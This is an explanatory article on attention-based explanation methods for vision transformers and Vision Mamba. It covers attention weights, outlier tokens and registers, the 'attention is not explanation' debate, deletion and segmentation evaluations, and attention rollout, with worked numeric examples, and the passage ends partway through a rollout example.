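# Attention-based explanations in vision transformers and state-space vision models

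## How an image becomes tokens, channels and a class score

Vision transformers and state-space vision models are neural networks that classify images. Both cut an image into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers, and pass the lists through a stack of layers that mix information between them. The model then gives each class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Attention-based explanations use how the layers mix this information to map the image regions that influenced the prediction.

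*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model built around attention, an operation in which each element of a sequence takes a weighted share of every other element. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced the words with pieces of images to create the vision transformer, or ViT. State-space models descend from the Kalman filter of 1960. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented a state-space language model that rivalled transformers of the same size, and two image versions, Vim and VMamba, followed in January 2024.

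### A photograph in a vision transformer

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has red, green and blue input channels. A ViT with 16-pixel patches cuts it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same learned matrix, the patch embedding, converts each patch's numbers into a vector of fixed width. This vector is the patch's token, and each of its coordinates is an embedding channel. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, the vector's width also happens to be 768.

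The patch embedding treats all patches alike, so the resulting tokens don't encode where each patch was in the image. The model therefore adds a learned position vector to each token. It also prepends a class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. The sequence then has 197 tokens, and their number and width stay the same through all 12 layers of ViT-Base.

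Each layer has two parts, and only the first of them, self-attention, moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function converts all of token i's scores into positive shares that sum to one (scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), and token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. In matrix form:

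A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),  O = AV

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the width of a query, and O is the output. A is the attention matrix, 197 by 197 here. The entry in row i and column j is an attention weight, the share of token j's value in the weighted average that forms token i's output. ViT-Base runs 12 copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel in each of its 12 layers. Each head has its own matrices and uses vectors of width 64, and another matrix combines the 12 results. One image produces 144 attention matrices, each with almost 39,000 weights.

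The other part of the layer is a small two-step network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both parts sit beside a skip connection, which means that the layer adds its result to the incoming token and does not replace it:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z)),  z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Here z is the input token, z″ is the same token at the output, and norm rescales a token to a standard mean and spread. Skip connections matter for explanation because they carry a token's existing content forward without applying any attention weight to it.

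After the last layer, the classifier multiplies the class token alone by a learned matrix. For ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, this gives 1,000 class scores. A softmax can turn the scores into probabilities, but explanation methods mostly use the class score, because a class's probability also changes when the scores of other classes change. The readout is the place where the classifier gets its input. With a class-token readout, the patches affect the prediction only through the information that the layers pass from them to the class token.

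### The same photograph in a state-space model

Vim, the model that Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Mamba*, introduced, starts in the same way: 16-pixel patches, a patch embedding, position vectors and a class token. It then has no attention at all. Its layers visit the tokens in order and keep a running memory, the state h:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In this recurrence, xₜ is the value of one embedding channel at token t, and yₜ is the output at that token. The state is a short list of numbers (16 in Vim). Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ how the new value enters, and Cₜ how the output is computed from the state. Each embedding channel has its own recurrence. In the smallest Vim, each block widens the tokens from 192 channels to 384, so 384 recurrences run in parallel.

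Older state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. Gu and Dao made them depend on the input. Linear maps compute a vector for B, a vector for C and a step size Δₜ from each token. The step size scales the B vector and sets Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is a learned matrix with negative entries that is the same for all images. A large Δₜ erases the state and replaces it with the current token, while a small one preserves the state and adds little of the token. This input-dependent recurrence is called the selective scan. Because the linear maps take in the whole token, each token both supplies content and helps set how much of that content and of the earlier state gets through.

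Gu and Dao give a simple case that makes the effect easy to follow. If the state is a single number, A is −1 and B is 1, the recurrence reduces to

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

with a gate gₜ between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Suppose three tokens bring the values 4, 10 and 2, and their gates come out very close to 1, 0 and 0.5. The state then goes from 4 to 4 to 3. The second token had the largest value and left no trace.

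A Vim block projects the tokens into two branches. In the main branch, a short convolution blends each token with a few neighbours in the sequence, and then the scan runs. The side branch produces a multiplier for each number the scan outputs, so it can suppress an embedding channel at a given token whatever its value. These multipliers are the block's output gate, which is different from gₜ above. A final matrix returns the width to 192, and a skip connection adds the result to the incoming tokens. Vim stacks 24 such blocks.

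A scan runs one way, so a token can receive information only from tokens earlier in the order. This suits text, but in an image the upper left corner would receive no information from the patches below it. Vim therefore runs a forward and a backward scan in every block, each with its own convolution and parameters, and adds their gated outputs. The class token sits in the middle of the sequence, with 98 patches on either side. Zhu and colleagues compared five readouts on ImageNet, and the middle token had the highest accuracy at 76.1%, compared with 73.9% for an average over all tokens.

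*VMamba* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) starts with patches only 4 pixels wide, which give a 56 by 56 grid, and later stages shrink the grid to 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side. Each block lays the grid out as four sequences (along the rows and along the columns, each in both directions), scans them separately and merges the results at every position. The final design has no output gate because its designers judged that the selective scan already did the gating. Other vision models have since used zigzag, diagonal, spiral and Hilbert-curve scan orders, which Rahman, Tutul and colleagues (2024) catalogue in *Mamba in Vision*.

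State-space vision models use scans because the computation in a scan grows linearly with the number of tokens, while in attention it grows quadratically. On images of 1248 by 1248 pixels, or 6,084 tokens, Zhu and colleagues found that Vim ran 2.8 times as fast as DeiT, a widely used family of ViTs, and used 86.8% less GPU memory. However, a scan never forms a token-to-token matrix to inspect, which makes the model's output harder to explain. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed how to reconstruct such a matrix.

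### Input channels are not embedding channels

Papers on these models use "channel" for two unrelated things. An input channel is a measured layer of the image, and an image may have many more than three. *Channel Vision Transformers* (Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos, 2023) uses microscope images of cells with eight channels (five fluorescent stains and three brightfield layers) and satellite images with 18. An embedding channel is a coordinate of a token inside the model. When Gu and Dao write that a state-space layer handles each channel independently, they mean embedding channels.

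The patch embedding computes each embedding channel as a weighted sum over all pixels of the patch in all input channels. For the eight-channel cell images, 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 numbers go into one token, and no coordinate of that token stands for a particular stain. Attention weights and scans then operate on these mixed values, so a map that scores tokens can locate a region of the image but cannot separate two stains within it.

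Blending the input channels into each token loses little information in ordinary photographs, since red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together. In the cell images, Bao and colleagues found little or no correlation between the fluorescent and brightfield channels, and a biologist may care more about which stain affected the prediction than about which part of the image did. Some models avoid the blending by giving each input channel its own tokens, but with eight channels this makes the sequence eight times as long.

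### Three things a map might show

An attribution map gives each pixel, patch or channel a score that is meant to show its part in a prediction. Methods that score patches arrange the 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph to produce a heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution more narrowly, as splitting one prediction, usually the class score, into a contribution from each feature. A heatmap alone does not show which quantity it plots, so a viewer can easily take it as the answer to any of three questions.

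Attention weights help show where the model read from. They measure how much information a token takes from each patch, but not what that information is. The class token may take 30% of its new information from a patch of sky, and that information may not change the score for "airliner", or may lower it.

*What added to the class score?* An answer here consists of contributions with a sign, and they should sum to a known total.

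The question *What would change the output if someone altered it?* concerns images other than the one at hand. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use the example of a car detector to distinguish between asking what makes this image a car and asking what would make it more or less of a car.

A linear classifier, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, shows how much a pixel's contribution to the class score can differ from the score's sensitivity to that pixel. The class score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Suppose one pixel has value 10 and weight 0.2, and another has value 0 and weight 5. The first pixel contributes the entire score of 2, but raising the second by one unit changes the score 25 times as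 much as raising the first by one unit.

Contributions also depend on a reference, a neutral image that stands for "nothing there". The sum above implicitly used a black reference, with both pixels at 0. With a grey reference, both pixels at 5, the first pixel contributes (10 − 5) × 0.2 = 1 and the second contributes (0 − 5) × 5 = −25. Changing only the reference makes the second pixel go from irrelevant to dominant. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive method needs a reference, whether or not its users state one.

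In a linear model, setting a pixel to its reference value lowers the class score by exactly that pixel's contribution. This need not hold in a neural network, which is nonlinear. For example, suppose a class score equals the larger of two patch signals, and both signals are 3. Removing either patch alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 3. Testing patches one at a time would therefore show no evidence for the class anywhere in the image.

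### Deletion tests and object masks

Most papers on attribution maps report two measurements. One is the deletion test, which removes pixels or patches in order of attribution and records how the model's output changes. Later work on both vision transformers and state-space models has followed the version in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). They computed a map for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, masked a growing share of the pixels, and recorded the percentage of images that the model still classified correctly. They masked from the most relevant pixel down ("positive perturbation") and, separately, from the least relevant up ("negative perturbation"). For each, they reported the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% masked.

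Some invented figures show the arithmetic:

| Order of masking | 10% masked | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 16.8 |
| Random | 70 | 52 | 34 | 18 | 5 | 28.3 |
| Least relevant first | 78 | 74 | 66 | 50 | 20 | 47.8 |

Accuracy in the top row averages 45 between 10% and 30% masked, and multiplying that by the width of 0.2 gives an area of 9. The remaining three strips add 4.5, 2.3 and 1. When the most relevant pixels are masked first, a good map makes accuracy collapse early, so a smaller area is better. A larger area is better when the least relevant pixels are masked first, because accuracy should then stay high. A map with no information would score close to the random row in both cases.

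Masking the most relevant regions first and masking the least relevant first reveal different mistakes. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that a map can give the background, or a rival object such as a zebra, small positive scores without penalty in the most-relevant-first test, as long as the target object scores higher. The least-relevant-first test exposes this error because it removes the rival first when a map gives it a negative score, so the target class keeps its lead for longer.

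Some papers mask whole tokens, and some track the score of one class instead of accuracy. Ali and colleagues, who ran the test on Vim and on a ViT, warn that the areas can be used to compare maps for the same model, but not to show that one model is more explainable than another. Masked images also look unlike the training images, which makes every deletion result harder to interpret.

The other measurement compares the map with an outline of the object. Chefer, Gur and Wolf used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images in which every pixel is labelled as object or background. They counted each pixel with an above-average score as object and compared the result with the labels. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the object covers 30, the map marks 40, and 24 of those lie on the object. Pixel accuracy is 78%, because 24 object pixels and 54 background pixels are right. Intersection over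 union divides the shared area by the combined area, which gives 24/46 = 0.52 for the object and 54/76 = 0.71 for the background. The mean of the two (mIoU) is 0.62. A third figure, mean average precision, needs no cut-off because it uses the ranking of the pixels, and it is higher when object pixels rank near the top.

Both measurements are still used. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) applies them to three sizes of DeiT, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) separately reports related measures of faithfulness and localisation for 13 attribution methods. Keeping them separate is useful because they assess different properties. The deletion test is meant to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model used. Overlap with an object mask is closer to a measure of plausibility, because the mask records where people see the object. If a model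 recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should have low overlap with the boat mask.

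## What one attention weight says about an image patch

The simplest attribution map for a vision transformer shows the class token's attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads and laid out on the patch grid. The map omits the class token's weight on itself. An ordinary forward pass already computes the attention weights, so the map requires almost no extra computation.

A bright patch in this map means that the class token gives a large attention weight to the token at that position. People usually want to conclude that the patch drove the prediction. That follows only if a large weight means a large contribution, the token at that position still represents the patch it came from, and what the class token received from it raised the score of the predicted class.

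### A weight multiplies a value

An attention weight scales a value vector, and the result depends on both. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value after the head's part of the output matrix. Suppose a linear classifier took its input directly from this output. Each patch would then add its weight times its class effect to the class score, where the class effect is what the patch would add if it had all the attention.

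If two patches have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and class effects of +0.1 and −2, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.07 to the class score and the second contributes 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The first patch is more than twice as bright in the attention map, but the second changes the class score more than eight times as much, and lowers it. A real ViT has a skip connection, an MLP and a normalisation between its last attention layer and the classifier, so its class score is not exactly the sum of these contributions, but none of these steps makes the weight a better measure of a patch's contribution.

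Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted value vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the weight α. They tested the idea on BERT, a transformer language model. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator token, which marks the boundary between two passages, although changing the separator's weights hardly affected the predictions. Using 992 Wikipedia sequences, Kobayashi and colleagues compared each token's weight with the norm of its value vector. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's large weights fell on short vectors, so little information passed. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put weight on a token with a tiny value vector and add little to its output.

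In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model, used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. At the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weighted norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Using weighted norms reduced the error rate, but choosing the best layer reduced it far more.

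A norm also has no sign. In the two-patch example it could at best recover the sizes 0.07 and 0.6, so the second patch would look like strong evidence for a class it counts against. A value vector can also be large in directions the classifier ignores. The norm measures how much a patch changed the class token, and finding the patch's effect on the class score takes a further step.

### Whether a token still represents its patch

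In the last layer of a 12-layer transformer, an attention weight applies to a token that the 11 earlier layers have already mixed with content from other positions. Suppose the token at a sky position has taken 40% of its content from an aircraft's wing. A weight of 0.5 on that token then amounts to 0.3 on the sky and 0.2 on the wing, but the attention map assigns all 0.5 to the sky. Attention rollout is meant to track this mixing through every layer.

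How much information a token keeps about the patch it came from varies greatly between models. Researchers measure this with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict some property from the finished tokens. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict each token's position on the grid. For ordinary tokens of the largest DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, the probe missed by 0.67 of a grid cell on average, compared with 14.15 cells for always guessing the centre of the image. For ordinary tokens of DeiT3-M, a medium-sized ViT trained on labelled images, it missed by 4.29 cells, not much better than the 5.35 from guessing the centre. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better result to its training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches. A linear probe can miss information stored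 in a more complicated form, so DeiT3-M's tokens may still encode location, but it would be rash to assume that each one represents its own patch.

### Background tokens that hold the whole image

Some tokens retain almost no information about their patch. Last-layer attention maps of many ViTs contain a few very bright spots on empty background, such as sky or a plain wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to tokens with about ten times the usual norm. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens finish with a norm below 100, while 2.37% exceed 150. These outliers separate from the rest around layer 15 and emerge only after about a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes examined had them. Darcet and colleagues also found that outliers form where the input patch is nearly identical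 to its neighbours and so adds little information.

Probes predicted a token's position with an average error of 0.79 cells for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. Darcet and colleagues then trained a classifier on a single patch token picked at random from each image. On a dataset of aircraft types, its accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary tokens and 79.1% with outliers, not far below the 87.3% reached with the class token. The gap between ordinary tokens and outliers was much smaller on ImageNet, at 65.8% against 69.0%. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model learns to recognise redundant patches, discards their content and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

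A bright spot on the sky in an attention map correctly shows the position from which the class token takes information, but that information may concern the aircraft, the runway and everything else in the picture. The map therefore doesn't reliably show which parts of the photograph the information describes.

Baxevanakis and colleagues reproduced most of these findings and narrowed others. Among tokens other than the class token, outliers again gave better ImageNet classification than ordinary tokens, with accuracies of 68.3% against 50.0% in the largest DINOv2 and 79.0% against 69.2% in DeiT3-M. But small models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B (OpenCLIP models learn to match images with captions) also have outliers, so model size does not determine whether they appear. In DINOv2-L, a bright spot can dominate the attention map even when its token has an ordinary norm, so checking the norms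 cannot rule out artefacts. Information was divided differently between outliers and ordinary tokens in Swin and PVT, two hierarchical models without a class token. PVT's outliers were worse for classification than its ordinary tokens, but their positions could be predicted from them perfectly.

In OpenCLIP, the attention weight and the value partly cancel, much as they do for BERT's separator token. Darcet and colleagues saw the outlier tokens clearly in the model's keys and queries, but not in its values. They suggest that the value matrix maps whatever is unusual about these tokens to almost nothing. The weights alone don't show this, because they are computed from keys and queries.

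### Registers

To remove the high-norm patch tokens, Darcet and colleagues added learned tokens called registers to the input sequence, let every layer use them and discarded them at the output. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%. The team trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models when registers were added. On the aircraft dataset, a DINOv2 model's high-norm tokens had given 73.3% accuracy, and the single register in a retrained version gave 71.1%, so the register now stored the information those tokens had held. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

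Registers had a larger effect on finding objects. LOST locates objects without labels by comparing the patches' attention features. Adding registers raised the share of images in a standard test set on which LOST placed a box correctly from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP, the share fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's values, which had never shown the artefact.

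Retraining a large model is expensive, and Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to control where outlier tokens appear without it. They tracked token norms across the layers of an OpenCLIP model on 1,000 images and saw the high-norm outliers appear right after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active on outlier tokens. They then took the ten neurons in the early layers that were most active at outlier positions, copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's strongest attention. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

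Moving the outliers to an extra blank token cleans up the attention map without any training. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. With DINOv2, the LOST score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Deleting the outliers does not work, because the model depends on the information in these tokens. When Jiang and colleagues set the same neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%.

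Jiang and colleagues tested whether an outlier still carries information about its patch. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, can mistake an object for whatever word is written on it. On about 1,000 photographs of objects with words written on them, it made this mistake 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the text lowered the rate to 7.5%, and painting over the text lowered it to 7.6%. Turning a patch's token into an outlier therefore removed the patch's influence on the prediction about as well as erasing its pixels did. If the class token's attention followed the outliers here as it did in OpenCLIP, an attention map would have been brightest on the text even though the text now had little effect on the prediction.

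Cleaner attention maps do not always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues compared last-layer attention with the object outlines in ImageNet-Segmentation. For OpenCLIP, the extra token raised mIoU from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, it made almost no difference, and the version trained with registers had a lower mIoU than the original (33.9 against 38.3) but higher pixel accuracy. A map of the patches also omits the class token's attention to the registers. The class token's weights sum to one only when the registers are included, so rescaling the patch weights for display hides how much attention went to the registers. This omission may matter more as models come to rely on registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images together, uses registers to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

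### The same artefact in Vision Mamba

Vim has no attention weights, but its tokens can lose information about their patches in the same way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Mamba ALSO Needs Registers*, plotted the norms of Vim's patch tokens and found high values across large areas of background. The problem was worse than in ViTs and appeared even in the smallest model. The outliers' average norm grew from below 100 in the early layers to over 4,000 by layer 23.

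Wang and colleagues tested which of Vim-Base's patch tokens hold information about the whole image by changing which ones the classifier received. Averaging all the patch tokens gave 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging only the 5% with the highest norms, about ten tokens, gave 81.0%, so these few tokens held nearly everything the classifier could use. The 80% with the lowest norms still gave 79.3%, which suggests that information about the class is spread widely across Vim's tokens and not confined to the high-norm ones. These figures cannot be compared with the single-token accuracies for ViTs because they come from averages over many tokens.

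Their modified model, Mamba-R, spaces 12 registers evenly through the sequence, because a token's position in the scan determines what information it can receive. It also uses the registers as its readout, reducing the dimension of their vectors and concatenating them into one. With this readout, accuracy was 82.1% with all registers at the start of the sequence, 82.6% with them in the middle and 82.9% with them evenly spaced. Vim-Base reached 81.8%.

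The accuracy gain came from reading all the registers. With 12 evenly spaced registers but only one used as the readout, the model got 81.7%, no better than Vim. The relevant result for explanation is that the registers reduced the number of high-norm patch tokens and gave cleaner maps. Any method that reconstructs token-to-token weights for Vim has this problem with high-norm tokens, because even a correct weight on a background token does not point to background content.

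### One map for every class

A ViT computes its attention weights before it computes any class score, so the attention map is the same for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the same last-layer map serves as the explanation for "cat", "dog" and the other 998 ImageNet classes.

In the two-patch example, the effects of +0.1 and −2 were for one class. For another class, the same patches might have effects of −0.5 and +1, so their contributions would be −0.35 and +0.3. Both signs flip, although the attention weights are still 0.7 and 0.3. Averaging the weights over heads loses more information, because one head may collect evidence for the cat and another for the dog.

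Gradients are the usual way to bring the class in. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, cite a mathematical analysis by Lopardo and colleagues (2024) as showing that attention and methods such as gradients give related but distinct explanations. A model with one attention head and a linear classifier is simple enough to see why. Write cⱼ for the class effect of patch j, so that the class score is S = Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ. If the class token's query stays fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to token j is

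∂S/∂xⱼ = αⱼ [a + (cⱼ − S) b]

Here the vector a describes how a change in a token changes its class effect, and the vector b describes how it changes the token's match with the query. Both are the same for every patch. The attention map shows only αⱼ, but the patch's contribution to the score is αⱼcⱼ. The gradient is related to the weight because it contains αⱼ as a factor, but it also depends on whether the patch's class effect is above or below the current score. In the example, S is −0.53, so cⱼ − S is +0.63 for the first patch and −1.47 for the second. Drawing more attention to the first patch would raise the score and drawing more to the second would lower it, which the weights 0.7 and 0.3 don't show.

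### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

The best-known dispute over attention weights began with text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested mostly LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The LSTMs processed each text in both directions, and a single attention layer then averaged their outputs.

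For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With the LSTM, average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. Agreement between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was similarly weak. With a much simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

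The formula above explains much of that difference. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which removes the term with b. In the simple network, a word's gradient score is then roughly its attention weight times the size of its effect, so the rankings have to be similar. The LSTM has the same mixing problem as ViTs. Every vector that reaches its attention layer already contains information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a position is no longer a weight on one word.

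For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else alone. In one version they shuffled the weights at random, and in another they searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the original that kept the output almost the same. Both methods often produced different weights with almost the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 either way. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a heatmap cannot show that "waste" was responsible for the prediction if a completely different heatmap fits the same prediction.

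Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and it would never produce the weights inserted from outside. The search for substitutes was also loosely constrained, because the model reduces a film review, which averages 179 words in the data, to a single number that many weightings will give. Finding a second explanation also does not show that the first is wrong, unless someone claimed that there could be only one.

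They ran four experiments on six two-class datasets, keeping the LSTM. In one, they made all attention weights equal. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) for telling hockey posts from baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so shuffling weights there could never have had much effect. For recognising diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped two datasets on which attention made no real difference. In another experiment, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On some data the weights varied considerably between runs, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found look less extreme.

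The remaining experiments concerned whole models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for giving the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. Such models exist for these tasks, though their weights differ less from the original than those Jain and Wallace found text by text. They then handed various sets of weights to a simple network that handles each word without its context, and measured how well it could do the task with them:

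| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights performed better than equal weights in every case, and clearly better than the adversary's in every case except anaemia. This is good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary and tend to be higher for words that matter to the task. It is weaker evidence that they show why the LSTM made a particular prediction, because a word can be informative about diabetes in general without having influenced the model's prediction from this patient's notes.

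The task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of adversary failed to produce different attention weights when trained for question answering and sentence inference. Models with more demanding outputs may allow fewer alternative weights.

### From sentences to images

Neither side tested images, and both limited their conclusions to recurrent networks. Some differences make attention weights seem safer to interpret in a ViT than in an LSTM. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 scores, so a substitute set of weights must satisfy many more constraints than it would for a yes-or-no question. The failed adversarial attempts to find substitute weights for question answering suggest that these constraints matter.

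Other differences point the opposite way. In Jain and Wallace's models, everything the classifier receives passes through one attention layer. A ViT's last layer also has a skip connection, which carries forward what the class token collected in the previous 11 layers. Scrambling the last layer's attention weights could therefore have little effect because the class token already holds the evidence. Images are also more repetitive than sentences. If twenty patches show the same blue sky, moving attention from one to another changes the heatmap but hardly changes what the class token receives, so substituting different weights without changing the prediction would prove little.

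The argument about mixing carries over best from text models to ViTs. Attention weights agreed closely with gradients when each vector stood for one word, but poorly when an LSTM had mixed the words first, and a ViT mixes its patches at every layer. The outlier tokens are the extreme case of this mixing. The evidence about them comes from image models and from interventions on the network itself, rather than from comparing two heatmaps.

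### Where attention maps do well

People kept using attention maps largely because of DINO, a method for training ViTs without labels that Caron and colleagues published in 2021. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, and one learns to match the other's output. Darcet and colleagues describe how DINO's last-layer attention maps highlight coherent parts of the image, often the whole object, without the bright background spots found in later models. They also quote a score of 61.9% for LOST with DINO, which is higher than the 55.4% for DINOv2 even with registers.

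DINO's attention map reflects a real property of the model and is useful for finding objects. It is limited as an explanation of a prediction because DINO is trained without classes, so there is no class score for the map to explain. A classifier later trained on DINO's class token will weigh the token's contents in its own way, but the map will be the same for any such classifier.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, measured how closely such maps follow objects in models including Vision Mamba. They compared object masks with maps of the relation between the class token and each patch. This comparison measures plausibility. Training with DINO gave better matches than training with labels for both architectures. ViT maps matched the masks better than Mamba maps, which had more noise in the background. Individual heads in the last two layers differed widely, and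 maps from the earliest layers marked the background more than the object. However, Yang and colleagues normalise their score so that a map that marks only the background gets the same top score as one that marks only the object.

Ayyar and colleagues defend attention on different grounds. They adopt the view that it may be one explanation of a model's behaviour, though not the only one, and argue that the weights are valuable once noise is removed. Their method keeps only the weights well above each head's average, because they reason that rare, strong weights are more informative than many weak, similar ones.

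There is also some direct evidence that attention is faithful, meaning that patches with large weights are, on average, patches the model uses. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran a deletion test on a ViT-based classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches by blocking them inside the attention computation instead of painting over them in the image. Removing patches in order of last-layer attention gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.407, against 0.512 for a random order, where lower is better. Attention also did better when they started with no patches and added them back, with 0.562 against 0.505, where higher is better, but the confidence intervals overlapped. These results come from one model on one hard task, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test cases.

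The same test indicates how much the lack of class information worsens attention's results. Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a chosen class's score, reached 0.336. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, so that it also gave one map per scan, its result worsened to 0.475, and plain attention did better.

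## Combining attention across layers: rollout and flow

Using a last-layer attention map as an explanation assumes that every token still holds information only from its own patch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the class token's attention back through the earlier layers to the input, where each token stands for one patch. Both use only the attention weights from an ordinary forward pass.

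### Rollout

Leave out the value matrix and the MLP, and a layer turns its tokens Z into Z + AZ, which equals (A + I)Z. Here A is the attention matrix and I is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection. The rows of A sum to one, so the rows of A + I sum to two, and halving them turns them back into shares. Rollout averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads to get Ā, adds the identity, halves the result, and multiplies over all L layers:

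Âₗ = ½(Āₗ + I),  R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

The map is the class token's row of R, excluding the class token's own entry. Each remaining entry sums the contributions of every route by which a patch's content could have reached the class token. A route's contribution is the product of the shares along it.

As an example, a two-layer model has a class token c and two patches, a and b. Each row below lists the shares a token takes from c, a and b, in that order.

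| Row | Attention weights | With the skip path |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, c | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, a | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Layer 1, b | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.45, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, c | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

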